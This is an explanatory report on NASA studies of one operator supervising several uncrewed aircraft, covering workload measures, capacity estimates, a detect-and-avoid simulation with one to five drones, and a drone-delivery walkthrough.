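# NASA research on one operator supervising several uncrewed aircraft (m:N operations)

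## What does it mean for one operator to supervise several aircraft, and why did NASA study it?

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board, so an operator on the ground is responsible for the flight. The operator works at a ground control station, which has the screens and controls for monitoring and commanding aircraft. In 1:N operations, one operator manages N aircraft at once. In m:N operations, a team of m operators shares N aircraft, where N is larger than m. NASA has studied both arrangements since the late 2010s, mostly at its Ames Research Center in California and Langley Research Center in Virginia. The aircraft range from small delivery drones to cargo planes and air taxis.

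A few companies already fly this way. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025), a white paper compiling the ideas of government and industry experts, reports that US operators needed a waiver or exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They mostly flew small drones where other aircraft are rare and air traffic controllers provide no routine service, as the drone company Wing did in Dallas. Under the experts' definition of m:N operations, the people on the ground are "supervising, responsible, and accountable" for two or more airborne aircraft. Automation controls each aircraft's path and has authority over many decisions, including decisions about safety, so an operator can be accountable for a choice that software made on an aircraft the operator was not looking at.

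### The supervisor's job

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe control of an aircraft as a set of nested loops. In the innermost loop, a person or an autopilot keeps the aircraft stable from moment to moment. The next loop is navigation, which involves reaching waypoints on time and staying out of forbidden airspace. The outermost loop is the mission, where someone decides what the aircraft is for and what to do when the plan stops working. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. Someone flying by hand must therefore attend to the innermost loop first, and has little attention left for navigation, let alone for a second aircraft. Cummings and colleagues blame numerous crashes of the Predator, a military drone, on operators who prioritized these loops incorrectly.

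In supervisory control, the operator sets goals and intervenes at intervals, while a computer continuously reads the sensors and moves the controls. Lacher notes that with some aircraft, a remote pilot may have no means of steering directly and may only be able to give high-level guidance.

The operator's remaining work is mostly monitoring the aircraft and answering questions. *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration* (Shively and Sadler, 2020) lists the operator's routine duties in a simulation that Ames planned with the ride-hailing company Uber. The operator would answer a fleet manager's questions, monitor the condition of the aircraft, check that they kept to their routes, and deal with minor trouble such as a battery problem or a weak radio link. The simulation would then introduce a contingency, an event that disrupts the plan, in this case a sudden airspace restriction.

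Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, compare supervising several uncrewed aircraft to the job of the "pilot monitoring" in an airliner, who follows the flight path, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary while a colleague flies. Automation takes the colleague's place in each uncrewed aircraft. The comparison somewhat understates the remote operator's difficulty, because a monitoring pilot watches only one aircraft and is on board it. Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017), in *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that a remote operator cannot feel turbulence or vibration, hear the engine or smell smoke, and has to get from a display what a pilot on board would notice directly.

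Handing the flying to automation does not make the operator's work easy. Hooey and colleagues observe that people are poor at passive monitoring, and supervising can be more mentally demanding than manual control. NASA responded with human-autonomy teaming, which means designing automation to share goals, information and tasks with a person as a crew member would. Shively (2022), in *Future Operations*, lists its ingredients: trust, two-way communication, displays that show the automation's reasoning, and "working agreements" that settle in advance who does what. In the version that Shively and Sadler describe, an agreement can let the software act and then inform the operator, act unless the operator vetoes the plan, or offer several options and wait for a choice. The arrangements that take less of the operator's time also leave the operator less involved.

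### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Workload is the mental demand of a task. Hooey and colleagues divide it into the effort of perceiving, the effort of understanding and deciding, and the effort of responding. Workload depends on the person and the circumstances as well as the task, so supervising the same six aircraft may be harder for one operator than for another. Overload is dangerous, but so is underload, because an operator may become complacent during a long quiet stretch and then face a spike of work when something goes wrong. Researchers agree that both conditions exist but have had trouble saying where either begins.

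Most NASA experiments have measured workload by having participants rate it themselves. On the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) questionnaire, people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers can look at the six ratings separately or combine them into one score. The Bedford scale, which British test-flight researchers developed for pilots, gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The pilot first works through a short decision tree about whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. They then pick the description that best matches the mental capacity they had left for other tasks. A rating of 1 means that workload was insignificant, and 10 means that the pilot had to abandon the task. Measuring spare capacity is useful when researchers are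 deciding whether to add an aircraft. On either scale, a rating that covers a whole half-hour trial can miss two minutes of high workload if the rest was easy.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, comprehending it and projecting what comes next. For example, an operator might see that a drone's battery is at 30 percent (perception), realize that this will not cover the planned route (comprehension), and foresee that the drone will have to land short of its destination in four minutes (projection). An operator with many aircraft may read every number correctly and still fail to realize what the numbers mean or foresee what will happen.

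The best-known freeze-and-question test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, asks about the state of the aircraft, and compares the answers with what was really happening. Chancey and Politowicz used it in a Langley study in which people watched recordings of two or four air taxis. Each trial had three 75-second rounds of questions, the first at least three minutes into the trial. Participants had to recall details such as each aircraft's position, altitude and heading, and whether it was climbing or turning. Unlike a workload rating, SAGAT can identify people who feel comfortable but no longer know what the aircraft are doing. However, it interrupts the work it measures, and it gives credit for remembering numbers that an operator could look up at a glance in real operations.

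### Why NASA took up the question

Conventional aviation assigns one pilot or crew to each aircraft. Aptima (2025), a company that later won a NASA contract on operator ratios, says growing drone fleets are straining this one-to-one baseline. If every delivery drone and air taxi needs its own pilot, a company with 200 aircraft in the air needs 200 pilots on duty, so moving pilots out of the cabin frees seats without lowering the wage bill. Kelley Hashemi, technical lead for autonomous systems at Ames, told AIN (2022) that the research addressed a "workforce constraint problem". Lacher gives two commercial reasons for wanting m:N operations: lower operating costs, which could open air travel to more people, and the ability to grow. Wisk, an air taxi developer, likewise calls the capability essential to "scaling quickly and affordably" in *Removing Barriers for Safe Multi-Vehicle Operations*.

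Those reasons for wanting a high ratio have no bearing on whether it is safe, and regulators had no accepted way to decide that. NASA's human-autonomy teaming laboratory at Ames listed open problems, including how much workload one operator can handle, how to staff for sudden spikes, how to keep people trained for takeovers that almost never happen, and what data could support a change in the rules.

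Most of the money for the central studies came from NASA's Transformational Tools and Technologies project. One of its sub-projects, Revolutionary Aviation Mobility, had the goal of producing a roadmap for approval of m:N operations by fiscal year 2027, with research on tools and techniques to support it. Its ambitions had limits: Chancey and Politowicz say that it aimed to make a small, representative set of such operations possible, without trying to settle the whole subject. Other projects paid for work on particular uses:

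- High Density Vertiplex studied busy takeoff and landing sites, and needed tools for a person managing a fleet.
- Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles dealt with uncrewed cargo planes. It belonged to Air Traffic Management-eXploration, the project through which NASA works on fitting new kinds of aircraft into shared airspace.
- System-Wide Safety took up designs that count on a human to save the day when automation fails.

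Ames and Langley split the work loosely by topic. Ames concentrated on how operators and automation should share the job. It ran simulations with Uber on roles and responsibilities, and with the air taxi company Joby on handoffs, in which responsibility for an aircraft passes from one operator to another. It planned further work with Joby, Wisk and the drone delivery company Zipline on communication. Ames also led much of the contact with industry through a joint m:N Working Group. Langley concentrated on how well a person keeps track of several aircraft, under the name MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans). According to Aerospace America, Langley's researchers first flew five real drones at once, with each supervisor watching only one, and then moved to simulations in which a supervisor watched several. Langley later awarded the contract to Aptima. The company was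 to help build a scientific framework for choosing the ratio of operators to aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA awards Aptima contract to help define safe human-to-UAV ratios* (2025).

### A simple estimate of capacity

Before running an experiment, one can estimate the answer from two quantities. Neglect time is how long an aircraft can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Service time, which some researchers call interaction time, is how long the operator then needs to put things right. The estimate, which came out of research on ground robots, is:

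**aircraft per operator = neglect time / service time + 1**

If an aircraft can be left alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of service, the formula gives a limit of 5/1 + 1 = 6 aircraft. While the first flies alone for five minutes, the operator can spend one minute on each of the other five, returning to the first just as it needs help again. If each aircraft needed two minutes of service, the limit would fall to 3.5, or three whole aircraft. The limit rises when better automation lengthens neglect time or better problem-solving tools shorten service time.

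Six aircraft is an upper limit, too high to use for staffing an operations center. At six, an operator's utilization, the share of time spent on tasks that demand attention, would be 100 percent. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell markedly above 70 percent. In the example, utilization is 67 percent with four aircraft and 83 percent with five, so the 70 percent rule alone lowers the limit from six to four.

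The formula also works only if aircraft need attention at different times. A storm or an airspace closure can affect all six at once. Because people solve hard problems one at a time, a queue forms, and if each aircraft needs a minute, the last one waits five minutes. Queueing models account for this by treating the arrival of tasks as partly random. An operator who switches to another aircraft also needs time to recall where it is and what it was doing. Adding fifteen seconds for this to each one-minute task would lower the limit from six aircraft to five. Finally, the formula treats all neglect alike, though a minute's delay matters far more for an air taxi with a failing battery than for a drone whose parcel will be slightly late.

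Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the calculation by putting it beside service time in the denominator:

**aircraft per operator = neglect time / (service time + waiting time) + 1**

They then tried to measure the waits. Twelve people, most of them with piloting or military experience, each supervised four simulated combat drones through two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for replanning and one with thirteen. Some of the waiting came from queues, but much more came from problems the operator had not noticed, which accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. With the waits included, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on which of four levels of automated help the operator had. Cuts of that size would reduce the six aircraft in the example to between two and four.

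More help from the software did not always reduce waiting. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Even with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, unnoticed problems reduced the predicted capacity by about a third. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The more useful result is that operators lost more time by failing to notice problems than by being too busy to deal with them.

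Shively and Sadler applied the same reasoning in NASA's program. They treated the achievable ratio as depending on neglect time, service time and how events are spread over time, and matched tools to each factor. Automation and working agreements would lengthen neglect time, prepared contingency procedures would shorten service time, and timelines that predict upcoming events would help the operator spread out the work.

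### From two aircraft to twelve missiles

By the time NASA began its own studies, military research had produced many conflicting estimates of how many vehicles one operator could control. Cummings and colleagues collected simulator experiments. For each, they recorded the largest number of vehicles an operator had controlled effectively and judged how much of the navigation and mission planning was automated. An autopilot handled the innermost control loop in every experiment.

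| What the operator controlled | Navigation | Mission decisions | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small military drones, no further aids | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| The same, with automated navigation | Automation proposes, operator approves | Operator | 2 |
| The same, with automatic alerts | Operator | Automation proposes, operator approves | 2 |
| Remotely operated aircraft | Automation proposes, or acts unless vetoed | Automation proposes, operator approves | 4 |
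| Combat drones, first study | Automation proposes, operator approves | Automation proposes, operator approves | 4 |
| Combat drones, second study | Automation proposes, operator approves | Automation offers choices or one proposal | 5 |
| Search munitions | Automation alone | Automation proposes, or acts unless vetoed | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Automation alone | Automation proposes, operator approves | 12 |

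Operators could supervise about four or five vehicles when automation gave some help with navigation and also proposed mission decisions for them to approve. Capacity reached eight and twelve only in the two studies where the vehicles navigated by themselves. The twelve in the last row is weak evidence of how many passenger aircraft one person could supervise. Unlike an air taxi, a missile travels fast and in one direction, has too little fuel to allow much time for reconsidering a decision, and does not have to land safely.

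Cummings and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. They had assigned automation levels retrospectively to experiments designed for other purposes. "Effective" control usually meant that an expert observer found the performance acceptable, so the studies had no common standard. In a later analysis that penalized missed targets and delays, the best number of combat drones per operator was two to four, and performance was much worse beyond about five. Automation also introduced errors. In one of the combat drone studies, operators got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually correct, and attacked more things that were not targets.

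### Whether the ratio is the right question

Some researchers doubted that it was worth looking for a specific number of aircraft per operator. Hancock, Mouloua and colleagues (2007), in *Provocation*, noted that a single drone still needed a whole team to launch, control, recover and maintain it, while designers hoped for four drones per operator in the near term and perhaps hundreds eventually. When considering how many drones one person can control, they answered "it depends". Their deeper objection was that demonstrating control of several drones doesn't establish that systems should be designed that way. They preferred one aircraft per operator, and expected pressure for more to lead to conflicting signals, overloaded decisions and confused responses.

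John Senders, a human factors researcher, replied that well-designed displays make it practical for one person to handle more than one machine, and that experiments had shown this decades earlier. He added that if operators work as one flexible team, the number of aircraft per person becomes irrelevant. Both sides agreed that design determines how many aircraft a person can handle, but they disagreed about whether designers should try to raise that number.

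*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), which reports a series of Israeli experiments with experienced military drone operators, shows how much a display can affect the number of aircraft one person can supervise. Five operators first monitored the health of five drones each by comparing figures on a screen with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and the operators could not imagine taking on a sixth. The researchers then showed all the drones' data at once and marked abnormal values. The time fell to two minutes and stayed there when the number of drones doubled to ten. The same five people took part each time, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

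With further changes, Porat and colleagues put the limit at 15 drones for an operator supervising them and three for an operator controlling them, which included managing the mission and the cameras. A ratio of operators to drones therefore means very little unless the operators' duties are also stated. They came to treat the ratio as an outcome of good design instead of a target.

Samantha Emerson, who leads Aptima's work for NASA, told DRONELIFE (2026) that the ideal ratio of operators to aircraft depends not only on the number of aircraft but also on surrounding traffic, the size of the area being watched and the human's role. In research presented at the working group's July 2025 meeting at Langley, the amount of communication an operator had to handle affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did.

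## What happened when pilots went from one aircraft to three and then five?

How many aircraft one person can supervise depends heavily on the job, so researchers at Ames kept the job the same and changed the number of aircraft. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues, 2019) describes a human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real people operate simulated aircraft. Each military drone pilot flew one 40-minute trial with a single aircraft, one with three and one with five. The order varied between pilots so that practice would not favor one condition. In every trial, the pilots had to keep their aircraft away from other traffic while completing as many surveillance missions as they could.

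The experiment grew out of NASA's work on detect-and-avoid systems. A pilot in a cockpit watches for other aircraft and stays "well clear" of them. An operator on the ground can't see them, so a detect-and-avoid system tracks nearby traffic, warns of conflicts and suggests maneuvers. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, had recently published requirements for these systems, but these were based on the assumption that each pilot had only one aircraft. The Ames team wanted to know whether the same alerts and guidance would work for a pilot with several. They deliberately kept the pilots busy to find out where the arrangement would fail.

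### The pilots' job

Monk and colleagues report sixteen pilots in their abstract but fifteen in their description of the method. In an earlier set of slides, *Multi-UAS HITL*, the same team (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) explained that they had removed one pilot's data because that pilot was an extreme outlier, with very slow responses and an unusually high rate of losing safe separation. The pilots were experienced, averaging about 1,700 hours on uncrewed aircraft and 1,300 on crewed ones.

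The simulated aircraft were modeled on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, and cruised at 110 to 140 knots. They flew between 5,000 and 12,000 feet in controlled airspace north of San Francisco, among background traffic representing a busy day. A retired air traffic controller and two general aviation pilots managed that traffic. The drone pilots had to coordinate with air traffic control when they changed destination or maneuvered around another aircraft, and they had to stay out of a circle around Sonoma County Airport. They entered a heading or altitude with a mouse or keypad and pressed "Send", and the aircraft carried out the command.

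Eighteen flags on the map marked possible surveillance missions, which the pilots could take in any order. For each one, a pilot sent an aircraft to the flag, set up an orbit of the required shape and size, started a stopwatch, and left the aircraft circling for four or five minutes. The pilot then marked the mission complete and sent the aircraft somewhere else. None of these steps was automated. Twice per trial, pilots were also assigned a more urgent sensor task by chat message, such as finding a downed aircraft or a fire on a video feed and photographing it. Only one aircraft carried a camera, so it had to do both sensor tasks regardless of fleet size.

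Each trial contained six scripted conflicts in which another aircraft would come too close unless the pilot acted. Four began with a yellow alert about 55 seconds ahead, which left time to consult the controller first. The other two began with a red alert about 25 seconds ahead and called for an immediate maneuver. When pilots had three or five aircraft, two of the yellow alerts came at the same moment for different aircraft.

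The display made this harder because it showed traffic from the point of view of only one "focused" aircraft at a time. The map marked threats to that aircraft and colored the headings and altitudes it should avoid. Every aircraft also had a small panel at the top of the screen, which the team called a baseball card, with its speed, heading, altitude and alert status. If an unfocused aircraft was in conflict, the pilot heard a spoken alert and saw a banner on its card. The pilot had to click the card to bring up that aircraft's traffic picture and steering controls. The pilot's other aircraft appeared on the map as ordinary intruders if they flew close enough to the focused one.

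### Avoiding other traffic

A loss of well clear means coming closer to another aircraft than the defined safe separation. Here the boundary was 450 feet vertically and about 4,000 feet horizontally, with a further margin of about 35 seconds' flying time. This is still far from a collision. *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023), which reports a later Ames experiment, uses the usual definition of a near midair collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

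The pilots lost well clear in none of 86 conflicts with one aircraft, 1 of 90 with three and 2 of 89 with five. In all three losses, the other aircraft penetrated less than 10 percent of the protected zone. One loss, with five aircraft, happened because the pilot reacted too slowly in a conflict that began with a red alert. In the other two, one with three aircraft and one with five, the pilot had already dealt with the conflict but turned back toward the planned route too soon, trying to keep the detour short.

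Monk and colleagues conclude that the detect-and-avoid system adapted remarkably well to several aircraft. The results are encouraging, but the experiment was too small to settle the matter. No losses in 86 conflicts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3.5 percent, and two in 89 with a rate of up to about 8 percent. With so few conflicts, it would be hard to tell whether the risk stayed flat or rose severalfold as the fleet grew. The count also leaves out the losses of the sixteenth pilot, who was removed from the data. This is a normal way to treat a statistical outlier, but a regulator would want to know about the slowest pilot in sixteen. The team also excluded two other losses, which they traced to a software fault in how the simulated aircraft flew.

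Pilots with five aircraft lost well clear in 2 percent of conflicts, which Monk and colleagues compare with 1 percent for pilots with one aircraft in a previous Ames study. *Validation of Minimum Display Requirements for a UAS Detect and Avoid System*, the slides from that earlier study (Rorie, Fern and colleagues, 2017), records 16 losses in 466 encounters, or 3 percent. The pilot had less than 25 seconds' warning in 11 of those. The other five come to 1 percent, so the lower figure probably counts only them. The rate with five aircraft was not alarming compared with either figure.

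A larger gap between the experiment and real operations is that pilots faced six conflicts however many aircraft they had, so the rate fell from six per aircraft with one to 1.2 with five. If each of the five had met traffic as often as the single aircraft did, the pilot would have faced 30 conflicts in 40 minutes, or one every 80 seconds. The single-aircraft rate was deliberately high, so that many conflicts should not be expected in service. Still, five real aircraft would meet more traffic than one, and the experiment left out the added workload.

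### When two alerts came at once

On average, pilots sent their first command to avoid a conflict 12.1 seconds after the alert with one aircraft, 15.0 seconds with three and 15.2 with five. When the only conflict involved the focused aircraft, they took between 12 and 13 seconds however many aircraft they had. When the only conflict involved an unfocused aircraft, they took about 15 seconds because they had to switch the display first. Among single conflicts, the number of aircraft had no statistically significant effect on response time.

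When two aircraft had conflicts at the same time, pilots usually dealt with the focused aircraft first, in about 17 seconds, and did not send a command to the other one until about 30 seconds after its alert. The yellow alert came 55 seconds before a loss of well clear, so by then about 25 seconds remained and the alert was turning red. Some pilots did not know about the second conflict until the alert turned red and another spoken alert sounded. They later asked for more distinct sounds when two aircraft were in conflict at once.

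The pilots had enough time because both of these conflicts always began with a yellow alert. The team never tested two red alerts at once. Pilots with five aircraft took about 11 seconds to respond to a red alert, so dealing with two in turn might have taken about 22 of the 25 seconds available. The team also had no conflicts arise while a pilot was busy with a sensor task, which could have been difficult too.

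### Missions completed and time wasted

According to the abstract, pilots' ability to perform missions efficiently "drastically decreases" as they take on more aircraft. Whether that is fair depends on which measure is used. In the table below, the first, fifth and sixth rows are the team's averages, and the other three are calculated from them.

| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
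| Surveillance missions completed | 2.94 | 9.31 | 12.69 |
| Missions per aircraft | 2.94 | 3.10 | 2.54 |
| Missions gained per added aircraft | – | 3.19 | 1.69 |
| Missions per aircraft, counting two sensor tasks | 4.94 | 3.77 | 2.94 |
| Time off course after a conflict | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Extra time in orbit per mission | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |

Pilots completed more missions in total as they took on more aircraft, and a pilot with five completed more than four times as many as a pilot with one. The number of missions per aircraft rose slightly at three aircraft, and at five it was only 14 percent lower than at one. Based on these figures alone, "drastically" seems too strong.

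However, comparing missions per aircraft favors the larger fleets. The single aircraft had to do both sensor tasks and make all six detours around traffic, while in the other trials several aircraft shared the detours and only one had to break off for the sensor tasks. If pilots finished both sensor tasks and each took about as long as an ordinary mission, counting them as missions gives an output per aircraft of 4.94, 3.77 and 2.94 for one, three and five aircraft, a drop of 40 percent. The sensor tasks don't distort the gain from each added aircraft, because pilots had the same two in every trial. Going from one aircraft to three added 3.19 missions per extra aircraft, and going from three to five added 1.69, about half as much. Part of that decline may be due to the limited supply of missions, since a very fast pilot with five aircraft could in principle finish all 18, but the average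 was well short of that.

The time in orbit supports the abstract's wording best. With one aircraft, pilots moved on about 16 seconds after a mission's required time was up, roughly as long as it took to enter a command and talk to the controller. With five, they were more than three and a half minutes late on average, and a mission that should have taken four minutes took over seven. Multiplying the average delay by the number of missions gives about 45 minutes of needless circling per trial, or 23 percent of the five aircraft's 200 minutes of total flying time. The share was 10 percent with three aircraft and 2 percent with one. The single aircraft completed a mission about every eight minutes, and at that pace those 45 minutes would have allowed about five more missions.

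The pilots finished missions late much more often than they carried them out incorrectly. In their 2018 slides, Rorie and colleagues report that pilots carried out 93 percent of missions correctly with one aircraft and 91 percent with five, but the share that ended within 30 seconds of the assigned time fell from 87 percent to 25 percent.

Adding the fourth and fifth aircraft raised each pilot's output by 36 percent but left expensive aircraft circling over places they had finished with. A company short of pilots might accept that. A company short of aircraft would be less willing to, as would one whose aircraft run on batteries, because a delay of three and a half minutes drains the battery as well as reducing efficiency.

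### Tasks without an alert had to wait

Pilots responded to single conflicts about as quickly with five aircraft as with one, but they left finished missions running for minutes. Monk and colleagues attribute the difference to alerts. A voice and a colored banner signaled each conflict and drew the pilot's attention back to the right aircraft. There was no alert when an orbit had lasted long enough, so the pilot had to remember to check a stopwatch on one of five cards.

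Returning to course had the same weakness. Screen recordings showed that while one aircraft was turning away from traffic, pilots switched to another and worked on something else. The system had no spoken "clear of conflict" message, so they had to remember the first aircraft or notice that the warning had disappeared from its card. The missing message may also help explain why two pilots turned back too early. Replies to routine chat messages slowed as well, from 44 seconds with one aircraft to 69 with three and 81 with five, according to data from ten of the pilots.

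This fits what Cummings and Mitchell had found with combat drones, where operators lost more time to problems they had not noticed than to problems waiting in a queue. But the Ames experiment cannot fully separate these two causes of delay, because a pilot who ended a mission late may have forgotten it or may have known about it and been busy. Conflicts had alerts and orbits did not, but conflicts were also more important. The team had told the pilots that safe separation came first, and leaving an orbit late endangered nobody. Adding a chime to the stopwatch would have directly tested whether the lack of an alert caused the delays. The best evidence that alerts themselves mattered comes from the simultaneous conflicts, where some pilots overlooked even a top-priority threat until a new alert drew their attention to it.

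### Where the pilots drew the line

In interviews afterwards, the pilots said that three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage on their own. Rorie and colleagues give summed NASA-TLX workload ratings of 32 for one aircraft, 66 for three and 76 for five, so most of the increase came between one and three. One pilot called five "definitely the workload max" and found it exhausting.

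The figure of three aircraft deserves less weight than it may seem to. The pilots had tried only one, three and five, so they couldn't compare three with four. Monk and colleagues note that three agrees with earlier research, including the Israeli experiments of Porat and colleagues, but Porat's operators had a different problem. They were watching three live video feeds to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven of the ten gave up before the scenarios ended. The Ames pilots had only one camera and could use three aircraft with fairly little waste.

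The pilots mostly wanted help with tasks that had no alerts. They would have liked to set all mission routes and orbit times in advance and let the aircraft follow them, which would have removed much of the needless circling. For conflicts, they wanted the display at least to switch to the threatened aircraft automatically, and ideally to load a recommended maneuver for them to approve. About 70 percent said they would be comfortable with the system avoiding traffic on its own when a threat needed immediate action.

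Monk and colleagues suggested that an automatic return to course could save time too, but warned that the software would have to find a path free of traffic and allow for coordination with the controller. Ames later tested the idea in two experiments with one aircraft per pilot. In the first, described in *Display and Automation Considerations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (Sadler, Rorie and colleagues, 2020), four of five pilots were comfortable with automatic return and three of five with automatic avoidance. The pilots liked the combination best when a sound marked the switch from avoidance to return. In his plan for the experiment, *Automatic Execution of Collision Avoidance and Return to Course Analysis* (2019), Sadler had expected pilots to be comfortable with the automation but slow to notice when it failed to act.

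The second experiment showed why returning to the route is hard to automate. Smith and colleagues had twelve helicopter pilots fly a simulated air taxi whose autopilot waited for a "clear of conflict" message, and then a few more seconds, before heading back to its route. The pilots overrode it in 14 of 120 encounters, most often because it was about to turn back toward the aircraft it had just avoided. Pilots also turned back too early themselves, which caused all four of the most serious losses of well clear in the experiment.

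Little of this translates directly into a ratio for commercial fleets. A delivery drone or air taxi normally flies a planned route from one place to another, so its operator would have no orbits to set up or time by hand, and much of the waste the Ames team measured would not arise. But the Ames pilots had no landings to supervise, no passengers, and no scripted equipment failures. Wisk (2026) and NASA later simulated one supervisor with three aircraft, but those aircraft were autonomous and the supervisor's job was different.

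## Could one operator manage a fleet of delivery drones when plans had to change?

A delivery drone on a preprogrammed route needs little from its operator until something makes the route unusable, which may happen to several drones at once. Ames began studying this situation with Uber in early 2020, as part of a plan to deliver food by small drone (0.55 to 55 pounds, by the FAA's definition). Joby later became NASA's partner. The COVID-19 pandemic kept participants away from the laboratory's controls, so the researchers showed them slides or took their commands by voice, and both methods limit what the results can prove.

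### How drones fly under UTM

Uncrewed aircraft system (UAS) traffic management, or UTM, is a set of shared digital services that lets drone companies coordinate small-drone flights below 400 feet among themselves, without air traffic controllers managing them. NASA began developing it in 2013. *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations* (Smith, Sadler and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Before a flight, the operator submits a plan through a UAS service supplier, giving a volume of airspace and the times when the drone will be inside it. The supplier's software is linked to that of other suppliers, and this network checks the plan against other flights and any restrictions. It also passes on warnings about storms or new obstacles.

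*Lessons Learned* (Braun, 2025) gives an example of such a plan from a later Ames simulation. Each route segment was one nautical mile long, so a drone flying at 60 knots would cross it in a minute. The scheduling rules kept drones on the same path one minute apart.

Once a drone is in the air, its operator has to keep it inside the planned volume and clear of aircraft, terrain, bad weather and closed airspace. If it strays or develops a fault, the operator must correct the problem or, if that is impossible, notify others who may be affected and carry out a predictable contingency plan. Under UTM, each company decides how many drones to assign to each pilot.

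The system has been used outside the laboratory. The FAA's *UPP Technical Summary Report* records successful demonstrations in which operators shared their flight plans and a service supplier created an airspace closure. Around Dallas–Fort Worth, the delivery companies Wing and Flytrex exchange plans through a service that adjusts flight paths automatically. The service grew to handle thousands of such flights a month in less than a year, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication.

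Such a closure, called a UAS Volume Reservation, restricts a block of airspace, sometimes without notice, for example because a fire department needs it. *BVLOS UAS Cargo Delivery Simulation* (Wolter, Morgan Ruszkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes what the people flying a single simulated cargo drone over North Dakota had to do when airspace closed suddenly. In one run, the drone had nearly crossed the area when the closure appeared, so continuing was reasonable. In another, the operator had to replan the route in flight. Operators could also change speed or hover, but only if the drone stayed within its plan's time window. One long hover put the drone out of conformance with its plan.

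An operator with several drones has to make this judgment for each of them. The operator must find out which routes cross the closed area and which drone will get there first, then choose a response for each drone before it arrives. At 60 knots, a drone three nautical miles from the boundary will reach it in three minutes. If four drones are that close, the operator has an average of 45 seconds for each.

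### Nine drones over San Diego

Ames and Uber Elevate, Uber's aviation arm, spent February to May 2020 designing displays and scenarios for a food delivery operation. They assessed the designs with a cognitive walkthrough, in which researchers lead people through a task step by step and ask for their opinions. Six experts from Uber tried an early version. In July, ten other experts went through the final version in individual video calls that averaged 90 minutes. Together, the ten had about 29,000 flight hours in crewed aircraft and 12,700 in uncrewed ones.

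The experts looked at PowerPoint slides and imagined supervising nine drones over San Diego. The drones carried food from one restaurant to nine addresses on flights of about 20 minutes, starting and ending at a base called a hive. One display showed a map of the drones and their routes. The other showed each drone's progress and battery power on a timeline, along with its health and whether it was following its plan.

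Nothing went wrong in the first scenario. In the second, one drone's battery failed and the drone switched automatically to a backup. In the third, a sudden closure affected four drones within several minutes. The operator could reroute a drone, move its waypoints or send it back to base. The fourth scenario combined the closure with a battery failure on a fifth drone.

After each scenario, the experts rated its risks from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning a more likely or more severe risk. The medians below are calculated from the individual ratings that Smith and colleagues published.

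| | Battery fault | Airspace closure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones affected | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Likelihood of happening | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Likelihood of successful resolution | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Severity if resolved | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Severity if not resolved | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Experts who wanted immediate action | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The experts thought a closure was slightly more likely than a battery fault, but they worried more about batteries because a drone without power falls on whatever is below it. They were confident that an operator could resolve either problem. When both happened together, the number who wanted immediate action doubled, even though only one more drone was affected than in the closure alone, and it switched to its backup battery automatically. Having to choose between two different kinds of problem may have seemed more pressing than having several drones with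 the same one. The scenarios also grew steadily more complicated, so the experts may have rated the last one as more urgent simply because it came after easier ones.

The experts also chose how much automation they would be comfortable with, on a six-step scale from none to full. Their average answer fell between "conditional" and "high". Under conditional automation, the operator doesn't have to monitor the environment but must always be ready to take control. Under high automation, the drone can do everything by itself in certain conditions, and the operator can choose to take over. Two of the ten experts wanted full automation in every scenario, according to the early results Shively and Sadler presented.

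In conversation, they described a somewhat different arrangement. The software would handle speed, altitude, stability and power, and would offer the operator options when something went wrong. It would carry out an option itself only if the operator could not, for example because the operator was incapacitated or the problem needed calculations too fast for a person. The operator would act as a manager, monitoring the fleet, approving or rejecting the software's proposals and having the final say. One expert objected to being liable for a flight without having any influence over it: "if I'm unable to affect the outcome, then I have no meaningful control."

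These answers are hard to reconcile. Someone who must approve every decision has to follow what is happening, which is unnecessary under the definition of conditional automation. Approval also takes time, which adds up when a closure affects many drones at once.

The experts also wanted more information and more control than the design gave them. They asked for details of weather, terrain and nearby traffic, and for each drone's speed and altitude. They wanted to be able to change those speeds and altitudes, order a drone to hover or make an emergency landing, and apply several remedies at once. One said "you can't have too much information", while another wanted to understand the whole display at a glance. They liked the idea of passing drones to a colleague when things got busy, and Ames later studied such handoffs with Joby.

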